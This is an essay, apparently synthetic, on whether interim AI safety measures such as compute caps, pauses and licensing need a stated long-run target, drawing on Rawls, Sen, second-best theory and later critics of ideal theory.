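# Whether interim AI safety measures need a stated long-run target to be justified

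## What counts as an interim measure and what counts as a target

An interim AI safety measure is a restriction on developing or deploying AI that its supporters present as temporary or as a first step. Governments, AI companies and campaign groups have all proposed such measures. Many of the proposals include little or no description of the future they should lead to. Critics object that this leaves the measures without a proper justification. Supporters reply that a person can have good reason to stop something dangerous before knowing what should replace it.

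A proposed cap on computing power illustrates the disagreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that forbids anyone to train an AI system with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing power, or "compute". Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much compute as it allows. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every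 domain), possibly for decades, but to keep the cap only until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous".

Anyone asked to live under such a cap can fairly ask how long it will last and what it will lead to. The AI company Anthropic faced a version of this question in June 2026. Its *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development so that safety research and social institutions could catch up. Hahn (2026), in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, asked "a pause toward what, exactly?" and called a pause without exit criteria merely a deferral.

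Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, phrased this as a question about destination, but the questions that follow it in the article are about what must happen before development resumes: what alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) must achieve, how well people must understand what happens inside the systems, what governance must exist, and who verifies it. Someone could answer all of these and still have no view on what sort of society the pause was for. Anthropic had already conceded that nobody would find a pause credible without knowing what would start it, what would end it and who would rule on both, but none of these is a destination either.

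### The kinds of interim measure

Proposals differ mostly in what starts the restriction and what ends it. A fixed-term pause stops some class of AI development for a stated period, such as the six months that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. A pause triggered by a test result begins only when an evaluation finds a model too dangerous. For example, Meta's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot mitigate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* discusses using the size of a training run to pick out the models whose developers owe legal duties such as reporting and evaluation. Licensing forbids a developer to go ahead without an authority's approval. A ban until conditions are met has no end date. In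 late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

Thresholds and caps are easy to confuse because both are measured in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only a strict threshold is a cap. The paper compares eight proposals, four of which give figures, and their strict thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

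One plan can also use several forms in sequence. The plan in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) begins with a pause on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, made at the request of the US government, and adds compulsory registration for runs above 10^25 FLOP within about a year. It ends with an international agency that can lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can offer something like provable guarantees of safety. The United States may also lift its pause if other countries refuse to join, which would end the restriction even though no one had become safer.

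### Purpose, exit condition, intermediate aim, end-state

People who ask what a measure is "for" may want any of four kinds of answer, and the cap that Scher and colleagues drafted can be described in all four ways.

The purpose of a measure is the harm it should prevent, or the good it should secure, while it is in force. The main harm this cap should prevent is human extinction caused by a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival. Scher and colleagues add misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, and point out that someone who isn't worried about misaligned AI might support the halt for one of these reasons.

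An exit condition is the event, finding or date on which the parties lift, change or review the measure. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest candidates: an alignment field with years of demonstrated success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds cautiously. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) is more definite about who decides. An international agency may lift the limit if it has compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence, and a conference of member states reviews the limit at least once a year.

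Exit conditions have received little study. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes a "relaxation condition", on which the parties raise a compute limit, from a "termination condition", on which the agreement ends for good, and rates the main kinds. A fixed expiry date rates high on verifiability, since nobody can dispute the date, and low on accuracy, since the date does not track danger. (*Pause For Thought*, an essay on the debate over the six-month pause of 2023, records the same objection, that when the pause ended the world would be more or less where it had started.) Conditions based on progress in safety research and social resilience rate high on accuracy and medium on verifiability. Finke also observes that an accurate condition requires the parties to agree on why they are limiting AI, not just that they should. A state worried about engineered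 pandemics and a state worried about unemployment would look for different evidence before raising the same limit. The exit condition therefore depends on the purpose of the limit, but it need not depend on any picture of the society that comes afterwards.

An intermediate aim is a condition worth reaching because it leaves people able to reach whichever good future they later choose. Scher and colleagues come close to describing one when they argue that the halt would allow time to set up the governance that superintelligence would require. A world with a mature science of alignment and reliable monitoring of AI chips could build superintelligence carefully or decide never to build it. Some conditions, such as the globally monitored project, can be both an intermediate aim and an exit condition, which fixes when the restriction stops. A date can only be an exit condition, because it gives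 people no reason to want to reach it.

An end-state is the lasting condition of society that the measure should help bring about. This is the least developed part of the case for the cap. Scher and colleagues hope that superintelligence, when someone eventually builds it, will benefit humanity, but they don't discuss who would own it, how people would live beside it or what power people would keep. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, gives a fuller example in three phases. Measures in the first phase should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, which is a purpose. The second phase builds an international oversight system that does not collapse under rivalry between states, which is an intermediate aim. The third, called Flourishing, is meant to lead to powerful AI under human control and a civilisation that has ended disease and extreme poverty,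 which is a loosely drawn end-state.

"Long-run target" here means a stated end-state or a stated intermediate aim. Purposes and exit conditions are too immediate to count. The distinction matters because replies to the critic often offer only a purpose or an exit condition. For example, a campaigner who answers "leading to what?" with "no extinction" has given a purpose. That answer may be sufficient, but the parties disagree about whether it is.

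### Three complaints about a missing target

"You have no plan for afterwards" can express three different claims. The strongest is that a measure without a long-run target is unjustified, so nobody should adopt it however well it works in the meantime. A second critic may accept that the measure is justified but expect it to be badly designed. People who hope for superintelligence in thirty years would want a cap that leaves room for supervised experiments on strong models, while people who never want it might prefer to dismantle the chip supply chain. Drafters who have not considered which outcome they want may produce rules that serve neither. A third critic may accept both the measure and its drafting but doubt that voters and legislators will support a restriction that offers no hopeful picture of the future.

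Each claim needs its own evidence. Moral and political argument bears on justification, the record of past restrictions bears on design, and polls and campaign results bear on support. If voters turned out to respond badly to gloomy messages, campaigners would have a reason to change their leaflets, but this would not affect the case for a compute cap.

People nonetheless tend to make the claims together. A reader's comment on Krueger (2026), in *What happens after we stop AI*, first complains that "Stop AI" has a low ceiling as a rallying cry, since people want to hear that the future might be good. It then adds that stopping with no plan would be bad policy because society has already deployed so much AI and invested so much capital in it. The first point is about winning support, while the second is about the losses that stopping would cause. Handling those losses requires a plan for the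 transition that settles which systems keep running and who bears the losses, and one can write that plan without an opinion on the society of 2100. Hahn's "merely a deferral" has a similar gap. Delaying a catastrophe by ten years may well justify a measure despite its drawbacks, so calling a measure a deferral does not by itself show that it lacks a justification.

Having a target is also different from stating it publicly. Krueger, who wants AI development stopped, has aims for the pause, including better collective decision-making, processes that would set the pace of AI by the common interest instead of competitive pressure, and a new bill of rights for the information age. But he proposes waiting until after the stop to decide what comes next, partly because people who agree on stopping may disagree sharply about the role AI should have in society, and partly because he thinks everyone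 should get a say. Conversely, a government could publish a vision of the future that had no influence on the rule it was attached to. A critic who demands a target should therefore make clear whether the objection is to having no aim or to not disclosing it. Keeping an aim private raises questions about candour toward the people the measure binds, even if the aim is excellent.

### Rawls on ideals and reform

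The belief that reformers need a picture of the goal is much older than AI. Its best-known modern version comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called a theory "ideal" if it works out what justice requires, assuming that everyone acts justly and that society is rich and developed enough to be just. Non-ideal theory drops one or both assumptions and deals with what people should do when others act unjustly or when conditions are too harsh for full justice. *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (Valentini 2012) illustrates the difference with a wealthy woman in an unequal society. She can use ideal theory to work out what share of her money would end poverty if all the other wealthy people gave their share as well, but not how much to give when they refuse.

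On this definition, a compute cap belongs to non-ideal theory. The cap would need no inspectors if every developer could be trusted to obey it, but most of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted deals with finding chips, inspecting data centres and punishing violations.

Rawls later gave the two terms a further sense, which bears more directly on interim measures. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), ideal theory sets a long-term goal for reform, and non-ideal theory concerns how to reach or approach that goal, "usually in gradual steps". Valentini labels these "end-state" and "transitional" theory. Rawls wrote that non-ideal theory "lacks an objective" until someone has identified the ideal "at least in outline", so he did not require a detailed plan. He was also writing about the justice of whole societies and the relations between peoples, and applying his view to an emergency limit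 on one technology takes a further argument.

A reformer might use an ideal in three ways. The first is as a standard of comparison, judging one arrangement better than another if it is closer to the ideal. Someone choosing between a cap at 10^24 FLOP and a licensing scheme would ask which leaves society closer to that ideal. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen denies that such judgments need an ideal.

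A long-run target might serve as a destination, helping reformers avoid steps that improve matters now but make something better harder to reach. A cap might be such a step if the monitoring system built to enforce it later became an obstacle to free government. The philosopher A. John Simmons defends Rawls on this ground.

The remaining purpose of an ideal is to test which means are permissible. Valentini gives the example of a civil war that would quickly bring about a just order but cause much death and suffering. The order may be desirable even though the war is impermissible. The compute cap raises a milder form of the problem, since Scher and colleagues would outlaw some AI research and have states interview researchers to check that they comply. They acknowledge that parts of the scheme could be misused for authoritarian ends. It is debatable whether judging such methods requires a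 theory of the perfect society or only familiar convictions about rights and necessity. An ideal that fails to serve one of these purposes could still be useful for another.

### A strong and a weak form of the question

The thesis has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that an interim measure is never justified without a long-run target, so a single justified measure without one would refute it. The weak form is that a target is sometimes useful, because people who have one will choose or design certain measures better than people who do not. One good example is enough to establish the weak form, so the main task is to find out which measures benefit from a target, and how much.

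The strong form also makes a different claim depending on what "target" means. If it means "purpose", almost everybody will agree, because a restriction that prevents no harm and secures no good is arbitrary. If it means "exit condition", the claim is debatable. Finke, for example, recommends that states bring a compute limit into force first and give a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for relaxing it. If it means "end-state" or "intermediate aim", the claim is more demanding still, and the plausibility of the version about purposes doesn't support it.

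## Whether comparing measures requires an ideal

One argument for the strong form of the thesis rests on the meaning of "better". Calling a compute cap an improvement means that a world with the cap is better than a world without it. On one view, a society is better, or more just, than another only if it is closer to the ideally just society. Someone who has no idea what that society is like would then be unable to assess any reform.

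Barrett (2022), in *Deviating from the ideal*, calls this the benchmark view. Some rankings do work this way. His example is a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest, where judges rank contestants by how closely they resemble Chaplin. The judges need to know what Chaplin looked like to rank anyone, and they can explain their ranking only by referring to him. They can't simply favor longer moustaches, for example, because a moustache can be too long or too short.

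Defenders of the benchmark view can accept that people are less helpless about justice than that judge. Rawls treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point, which people know before they have a theory and which any acceptable theory must fit. The defenders claim that the ideal explains why such judgements are true, and that people need it in hard cases that their convictions don't settle, such as a choice between two ways of regulating AI.

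### Comparing two mountains

Amartya Sen replies that comparing two things generally requires considering only those two. In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture that preceded his book of the same name, Sen (2008) points out that nobody needs to know about Everest to find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí need not identify the perfect picture first.

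Sen's political examples work in the same way. He compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an imaginary United States that has solved this problem and kept all its others. Neither country is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into "just" and "not just" classifies both as "not just", although the imaginary one is plainly better. Adam Smith, the Marquis de Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft opposed slavery in a world full of other injustices. Such a theory would have given them no support unless they had taken on all the others too.

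Sen thinks an ideal is unnecessary for ranking societies and also insufficient, since it does not tell us how to measure each society's distance from it. Societies depart from an ideal in different respects, such as liberty and the distribution of income, and each of these has several dimensions. The ideal does not include a rule for weighing one departure against another. Even within a single respect, such as economic equality, knowing what perfect equality is gives little guidance on which of two unequal distributions is less equal. Economists have several competing indexes for this, and choosing among them takes a judgement about welfare.

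Sen accepts that the comparative approach will leave some pairs of societies unranked, because information is missing or because the considerations on each side are hard to weigh against each other. He also accepts that a series of pairwise comparisons need not identify a best society. He argues that a partial ranking is still very useful, because people can agree on many particular reforms without a complete one.

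The mountain example shows that some comparisons need no ideal, but the Chaplin contest shows that others do, so Sen still has to show which kind comparisons of justice are. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, suggests that justice might be like purity, because being purer simply means being closer to perfect purity. He adds that someone who can only make comparisons can say that slavery is less just than freedom but not that slavery is unjust. Such a person also can't treat "unjust" like "short" and define it as falling below the usual standard, because slavery would be unjust even if most people were slaves. To call slavery unjust, we need a line between the just and the unjust.

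But Estlund grants that comparisons are enough for choosing between options, and governments have to choose between interim measures. The threshold he defends can also be well short of perfection. On his reading of Rawls, a society can be fully just without being the best just arrangement. A government could set a similar threshold for AI without describing the best society that would meet it. For example, a rule that no company may expose the whole population to a serious risk of death would state a purpose, in the terms of this inquiry.

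### When resembling the ideal makes things worse

The most obvious way to measure a society's distance from an ideal, counting how many of the ideal's features it already has, can mislead. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956 with their general theory of second best. If an economy must meet several conditions to be perfectly efficient and something prevents it from meeting one of them, meeting the others may leave people worse off.

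Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng’s Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods that matter equally to consumers. In the ideal economy, the government taxes none of them. Suppose that the second good carries a 10% tax that the government can't remove, while the third carries a tax that it can. Abolishing the tax on the third good would bring the economy closer to the ideal, but if that tax is anything up to 9.6%, abolishing it lowers welfare, because consumers would then buy too much of the third good in place of the second. The best available tax on the third good is about 4.6%. If the fixed tax on the second good is 100%, abolishing a tax of up to 61% on the third lowers welfare.

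The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that people who know too little to work out the second-best policy should follow the ideal rule wherever they can. He assumed that a step in the wrong direction does more harm than an equal step in the right direction does good, so someone who cannot tell which is which should not depart from the ideal rule. Lipsey answers that this reasoning applies wherever the policymaker starts, so Ng's assumptions favour the status quo, whatever it is. He also thinks that the assumption about gains and losses fails for large departures, since no tax on peanuts, however high, could reduce a community's welfare to zero. Without that assumption, there is no general presumption in favour of any policy, including the status quo, and policymakers have to study the particular case.

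There are parallels in AI policy. An ideal society might have no inspectors in its data centres, because everyone obeys the rules, and it might publish all its research. Dismissing the inspectors who enforce a compute cap, or publishing every method of training AI more cheaply, would make the present world look more like that society, but it would also help anyone who wanted to evade the cap.

Defenders of the benchmark view sometimes reply that critics have misdescribed the ideal. An ideally just society may be like a body whose immune system stops disease from spreading, rather than one that never meets a germ. Such a society would include inspectors, so keeping them would not be a departure from the ideal. But a society in which nobody cheats still seems more just than one that catches its cheats. And a theorist who includes inspectors in the ideal because they are useful today has judged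 them before settling what the ideal is.

A more promising reply keeps the ideal but changes the measure of distance from it. The measure could be how much danger or oppression people face, rather than how many institutions a society shares with the ideal. A capped world with inspectors would then be closer to the ideal in the respect that matters, even if the ideal has no inspectors. With the right measure, this reply can handle any example in which a society resembles the ideal more but is worse. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from institutions to abstract principles, so counting the ideal principles a society satisfies is no more reliable than counting its institutions. A defender of the ideal needs a measure that gives liberty, safety and equality their proper weights.

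### The redundancy objection

Someone who can measure a society's distance from an ideal may no longer need the ideal. Suppose a theorist's ideal is a society without oppression, and she measures a society's distance from it by how much oppression remains. To use this measure, she must be able to tell which of two societies contains more oppression, so she can rank them without referring to the ideal. Barrett calls this the redundancy objection. It also applies if the theorist chose her ideal over rivals because it scored best on freedom and equality, since she could have used those criteria to rank actual societies.

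The objection doesn't apply to the Chaplin contest because the right moustache has a particular length, which judges can learn only from Chaplin. Nor would it apply to the benchmark view if justice required an exact amount of oppression, so that both more and less were worse, but Barrett has found no plausible principle of this form. Many people want a world with as much AI as humans can control and no more, but this doesn't supply such a principle either. They think this amount is right because more would be dangerous and less would forgo benefits. Less danger and more benefit are always improvements, so we can rank the options by those two values and work out the right amount of AI from the ranking.

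Philosophers still disagree about how far the objection goes. Wiens argued in 2015 that ideal theories are uninformative for ranking feasible options. He now accepts that a critique by Eva Erman and Niklas Möller was largely correct, and he has rebuilt the argument to avoid their criticisms. He leaves open that an ideal may be informative for other purposes. *Comparative Assessments of Justice, Political Feasibility, and Ideal Theory*, a reply to Sen, defends ambitious theories of perfect justice as long as theorists also consider what is feasible. This defense supports pursuing such theories, but it doesn't make them a precondition for every comparison.

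Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) goes further and argues that comparative theorising requires a theory of perfect justice. As examples, it says a theorist of reform must decide how to weigh principles of justice against each other and whether to sacrifice one generation so that later ones can live in a more just society. The first example is weak because Sen says an ideal fails to supply those weights. The second is stronger, but in it the ideal is a goal to reach rather than a standard of comparison.

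Barrett allows that an ideal can help somewhat. Any sound method of comparing societies must rank the ideal society first, so a firm conviction about the ideal rules out some methods. But a sound method must also rank terrible societies near the bottom, and he concludes that thinking about the ideal helps no more than thinking about dystopia. This matters for interim measures because their supporters usually have a clear idea of what they fear, such as extinction or engineered pandemics. If Barrett is right, a description of those outcomes can guide comparisons just as well as a description of a perfect future.

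### Whether coercive means must fit the ideal

Even if people can rank outcomes without an ideal, they may need one to decide what they are allowed to do. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose inspections and interviews. One could object that people who hope for a free society should not build it with searches and interrogations, just as a movement for democracy should run itself democratically.

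Taken literally, this rule is too strict. An ideal society would be peaceful, but it doesn't follow that people may never use force against a despot. Defenders of the rule therefore tend to require only that the means respect the values behind the ideal, such as privacy and freedom of inquiry. The redundancy objection then applies again, because those values can settle the matter without the ideal. A government that wants to question researchers can ask whether questioning is necessary to find hidden training runs, whether the intrusion is proportionate to the danger, and whether the researchers can appeal to a court. People with very different hopes for the year 2100 could agree on the answers.

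Another view is that the distance between a society and the ideal determines how drastic the means of reform may be. Rawls thought that in a nearly just society only nonviolent disobedience was acceptable, while a deeply unjust society might warrant more militant resistance. Barrett tests this idea with two cases. In the first, people discover slavery in a society they had believed free of it, which may well justify harsher means. In the second, they learn nothing new about their society but adopt a loftier ideal. They used to think that people's prospects should depend only on their talents and choices, and now they think that talents should not count either. Their society is now further from their ideal, but it would be odd if violence became permissible for that reason. How drastic the means may be seems to depend on how bad present injustices are and whether the means would work.

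Barrett's test also applies to inspections. Evidence that several companies were hiding large training runs would strengthen the case for searching their data centres, but a more attractive picture of life after superintelligence would not. Barrett presents the test as tentative, and it relies on intuitions about a few cases. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a government must describe its ideal society before it can justify inspections.

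### Two versions of a compute cap

Suppose a government must choose between two versions of a 10^24 FLOP cap. Under the lighter version, inspectors count AI chips and visit data centres. Under the stricter version, they may also interview researchers and stop research into more efficient training methods.

If the extra powers would not catch or prevent any violations, the lighter cap protects people equally well and intrudes less, so anyone who gives any weight to privacy or free inquiry should prefer it. Someone who hopes for superintelligence in thirty years and someone who hopes that nobody ever builds it can agree on this ranking without discussing those hopes.

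The choice is harder if the extra powers would uncover hidden projects, because the government must then decide how much intrusion to accept for a given reduction in danger. Two people with the same ideal can disagree about this. Both may want a future in which research is free and nobody faces extinction, but only one of them may accept the interviews as a way to get there. Stating the shared ideal would not resolve their disagreement. They need better evidence about hidden projects and a view on how to weigh safety against liberty when they cannot have all of both. If they still disagree, the two caps may be one of the pairs that Sen would leave unranked.

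Estlund points out that a ranking alone is useless when people must choose between causes with different chances of success. Suppose the stricter cap would be twice as great an improvement on the present as the lighter one but has only half the chance of becoming law. Campaigning for either is then equally worthwhile. To work this out, a campaigner must know how large one improvement is relative to the other, which a ranking doesn't show. But the campaigner doesn't need to know how far either cap is from perfection. Estlund compares such cases to points on a line, where two points can be twice as far apart as two others even if the line has no beginning or end.

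A fair comparison of the caps still requires forecasts of what is likely to happen under each version, including what people would lose by waiting. A cap delays the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, and the stricter version may delay them for longer. None of the forecast futures has to be ideal. Whether a cap might prevent a better arrangement later is a separate question, which depends on the role of an ideal as a long-term goal.

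### Ideal theory in AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics took up this debate in work on making software treat people fairly. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that most technical work on fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers begin with an idea of a fair world, such as one where race makes no difference to who gets a loan. They turn it into a fairness metric, a formula for how far a system's decisions depart from that world, and then adjust the system to reduce the departure.

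Fazelpour and Lipton find weaknesses in each step of the benchmark view. The ideal may leave out whole kinds of injustice. A judge who denies parole to every defendant, regardless of the facts, satisfies a metric of equal treatment between groups, although each defendant has a serious complaint. The ideal also doesn't determine which metric to use. Starting from the same ideal, one researcher may require that decisions show no statistical association with race, while another requires that race have no causal effect on them. The two can reach different verdicts on the same case.

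The most serious danger is that moving a society closer to the ideal can do harm. If an ideal society would ignore race, ending affirmative action seems to bring the actual society closer to it, but may leave in place the effects of the past discrimination that the policy exists to address. This is the second-best problem again, here affecting real decisions about jobs and parole. Ideal theory also gives little guidance on who should act when others neglect their duties, because it usually assumes that people comply.

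As an alternative, Fazelpour and Lipton follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who starts from actual complaints, looks for their causes and asks who is able and obliged to remove them. In this method, ideals are hypotheses about what might solve a problem, and people should revise them if they don't work. A compute cap fits the method reasonably well because its supporters can name a danger, trace it to large training runs and assign duties to the companies and states that control the chips. The method also gives a reason not to treat a measure as the goal. A world with less compute may be no safer, for example if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less of it.

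Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, gives two reasons why AI ethicists are drawn to ideals. They come from many disciplines and can agree that fairness is good more easily than they can settle what it requires in a particular hospital or court. The technology industry also funds much of their work, which Estrada thinks encourages them to compare abstract models of fairness instead of confronting the companies. He observes that they rarely argue for prohibiting a technology outside narrow uses. He counts bans on facial recognition in several cities, which activists won by organising, among the few important victories. Estrada relies on his own observation of the field and does not measure how funding affects what researchers write. If he is right, a demand to agree on ideals first could favour companies that want to avoid any restrictions.

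*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) shows how safety rules might work without a shared ideal. It separates the goals an AI system should pursue from the things it must never do. The prohibitions come from negative human rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right to life, the right to property and the right not to be tortured. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would not bind every AI system, since there is no reason every system should have to provide it.

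Under this proposal, an advanced AI system would predict whether a court or similar body would judge a planned action to violate someone's rights, and drop the plan if so. Countries could adopt the same list of rights for their own religious, ethical or political reasons. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect agreement on the list to be much easier than agreement on human values in general, because even authoritarian governments would not want dangerous machines in their streets.

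The proposal offers no concrete technical method, and Bajgar and Horenovsky say that developers may need to add positive goals and other precautions. Rights also conflict, as free speech does with privacy, so courts would have to weigh them case by case, but courts already do this without agreeing on a perfect society. The proposal concerns how AI systems should behave, so it doesn't directly show that a state may stop companies from building them. It does show that people can design a long-term safety rule around a list of harms and leave the choice of positive goals to others.

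*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) draws on several traditions of thought about justice, including those of Kant and Rawls. It concludes that a just AI system must limit its pursuit of overall benefit where fundamental rights are at stake. Under such a limit, developers may not trade those rights away, whatever total benefit they are aiming for.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) raises a further problem for measuring progress against an ideal. It distinguishes three ideals that researchers call alignment. "Task Reliability" means that a system does what its developers intend, "Social Judiciousness" means that it meets an outside moral standard in realistic use, and "Takeover Avoidance" means that highly capable systems do not have goals that would lead them to seize control. The paper argues that developers sometimes cannot pursue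 all three together. For instance, if a developer intended something that the outside standard forbids, a system that obeyed would be closer to Task Reliability but further from Social Judiciousness. A government that described the aim of a pause on development as getting "closer to aligned AI" would therefore still have to say which failures it most wanted to prevent.

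## Whether reform requires a destination

Someone who can rank two measures without an ideal may still need an ideal to choose between them, because the better measure today may lead somewhere worse. Sen was right that nobody has to think about Everest to tell which of two lower mountains is higher. But a climber who hopes to reach Everest also has to consider where each route leads, since the easiest slope may take her up a minor summit with a deep valley between it and Everest.

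A. John Simmons gave the best-known defence of Rawls on this point in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He compares justice to height and argues that the relative height of two smaller peaks is decisive only when both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest one. Nobody can recommend a path to the highest peak without knowing which peak that is. Even if Sen is right about comparisons, that doesn't refute this argument, which concerns the order in which people should make changes rather than the meaning of "better".

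### Simmons's tests for a step

Hendrix (2010), in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?*, sets out the tests that Simmons takes from Rawls for any step towards justice. The step must be morally permissible, so it may not infringe anyone's legitimate interests too deeply. It must be politically possible, with some hope of becoming law as things stand. It must also be likely to move society in the right direction. Finally, reformers should deal with worse injustices before lesser ones. Philosophers can judge whether a step is permissible, but judging whether it is possible and likely to succeed takes political scientists, economists and psychologists.

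A compute cap could pass the first two tests without a stated target, provided that inspectors respected researchers' rights and the United States and China were willing to sign. The target matters for the test of success. Supporters of the cap would say that it succeeds if it prevents a catastrophe while it is in force. On Simmons's reading, however, a policy is effective only as part of a strategy for ending all of a society's injustices, and the goal must be "integrated, rather than piecemeal". Reformers should therefore sometimes choose the morally worse of two policies, if the better one would permanently block a route to that goal.

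Read strictly, Simmons's test is too demanding for an emergency measure. Before adopting a cap, a government would have to know how it fits into a strategy against poverty, racial discrimination and everything else. Simmons's defenders could soften the test by pointing out that humanity can't reach any long-run goal if it is extinct, so a measure that prevents extinction is a step toward all of them. The cap would then pass the test, but its supporters would no longer have to say which goal they are pursuing, except when choosing between measures that keep different goals within reach.

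The claim about minor peaks is also open to doubt. If people can never reach perfect justice, no minor peak lies on a feasible path to it, but it still matters a great deal which one they live on. People would still have reason to prefer a flawed democracy to a dictatorship, even if neither leads to perfect justice.

### How one reform can spoil another

Simmons needs some reason to think that the easiest improvements often lead away from the ideal. Barrett (2020) gives two in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, although he is a critic of ideal theory. He calls the first combinatorial complexity, in which two changes would each improve society alone but make it worse together. Some people think, for example, that generous welfare programmes and open borders would each be an improvement, but that the programmes could not survive the immigration if a country adopted both.

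Barrett's other mechanism is transitional complexity, in which two changes would be good together but making one first makes the other harder or impossible. For example, perhaps a country could sustain both welfare and open borders, but opening the borders first would reduce public support for welfare, so the country would never get both.

AI policy could produce bad combinations of reforms or bad sequences of them. A state inspectorate with access to every large data centre might be an improvement, and so might a strict secrecy law for dangerous research, but together they could create an agency that no outsider can check. A reformer who tackled each danger separately would miss this. She has to consider how all the institutions fit together to avoid bad combinations, and changes that are years away to avoid bad sequences. A goal that covers all institutions over the long run is very close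 to what Rawls meant by an ideal, which is why Barrett's mechanisms are the best support for Simmons's argument.

### A compute cap that weakens the next one

Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10^26 FLOP to train with today's methods and that states agree on a cap of 10^24. The cap leaves a hundredfold safety margin. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute, which reduces the margin. If the compute required falls by a factor of three every year, the margin lasts a little over four years.

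The cap may speed up efficiency gains, because it gives companies that want stronger models a new reason to pursue them. If the extra effort raises the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to fivefold, the margin disappears in less than three years. After three years, a dangerous system takes only 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap.

The states could respond by lowering the cap, but they would have to lower it to 8 × 10^21 FLOP to restore the original margin. Assume that an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. About 950 such chips could finish the largest run allowed under the original cap in a month, and about eight could finish the largest run allowed under the lower cap in the same time. Inspectors can find hundreds of chips by visiting data centres, but they might have to search offices, universities and homes to find eight. The lower cap would also fall within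 the range of small runs that the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues leaves unmonitored.

These figures are invented, and the real effect could be weaker. Researchers test new training methods by running experiments, so a cap that limited experiments might slow the search for efficiency as well as encourage it. But efficiency is only one way around a cap. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd names four drivers of recent progress. Two are forms of training. The others are the compute a model uses while answering and the software that lets it work as an agent, and a limit on training runs restricts neither.

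The example shows transitional complexity, but what the drafters needed was to foresee the search for efficiency. They could then have restricted that research from the start, as Scher and colleagues propose, or scheduled automatic reductions in the cap. Whether either measure is worth its drawbacks depends on how long the cap has to last. In a two-year pause the problem barely arises, because even at the faster rate a dangerous system would still need four times the permitted compute at the end. For a cap that should last for decades, efficiency research may be the greatest threat.

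An end-state can matter here because it affects how long the cap should last and how valuable the research is. People who hope for supervised superintelligence in ten years might allow efficiency research because they would want to use the results, while people who hope nobody ever builds superintelligence would want to stop the research at once. This supports the weak form of the thesis much more than the strong form. The first cap still reduced risk for almost three years, and a government could judge whether that was worth a harder problem later by comparing the two courses of events, without asking which was closer to an ideal.

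### What reformers cannot know

Gerald Gaus and David Wiens doubt that an ideal could guide reform even if reformers ought to have one. Their epistemic objection is that reformers do not know which institutions would be best if they existed, or which of those institutions people could ever establish from where they are now. Reformers also do not know which present steps lead there, partly because opponents respond to every step and new technology changes the conditions.

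Some defenders reply that an ideal need only state principles, which people can know without predicting anything. But principles alone don't determine which institutions to aim for. Three people could accept everything Rawls said about justice and still disagree about whether a free market, a capitalist welfare state or socialism would best realise it, and they would then disagree about whether nationalising health care was a step forward. Similarly, two governments could agree that AI should benefit everyone while one wanted a single international laboratory and the other wanted thousands of small companies.

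Complexity makes it harder to defend the view that reform requires a destination. On a single smooth hill, a climber can reach the top without a map by always going up. She needs a map in a rugged range, where many slopes end on minor peaks, but the summit is also hardest to find there. Barrett argues in *Social Reform in a Complex World* that the interactions that make it unsafe to fix problems one at a time also make it impossible to know enough about the ideal. Carroll similarly argues in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View* that finding the target and the way to it is much harder than Rawls and Simmons suggest.

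In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gaus argues that reformers know most about societies similar to their own, and less about those further away. If the best nearby improvement also leads toward the ideal, the ideal makes no difference to what they should do. Otherwise, they have to choose between a fairly certain local gain and pursuit of a much less certain ideal. If they keep choosing the ideal, they may put up with injustice for a long time, only to find that the ideal was mistaken.

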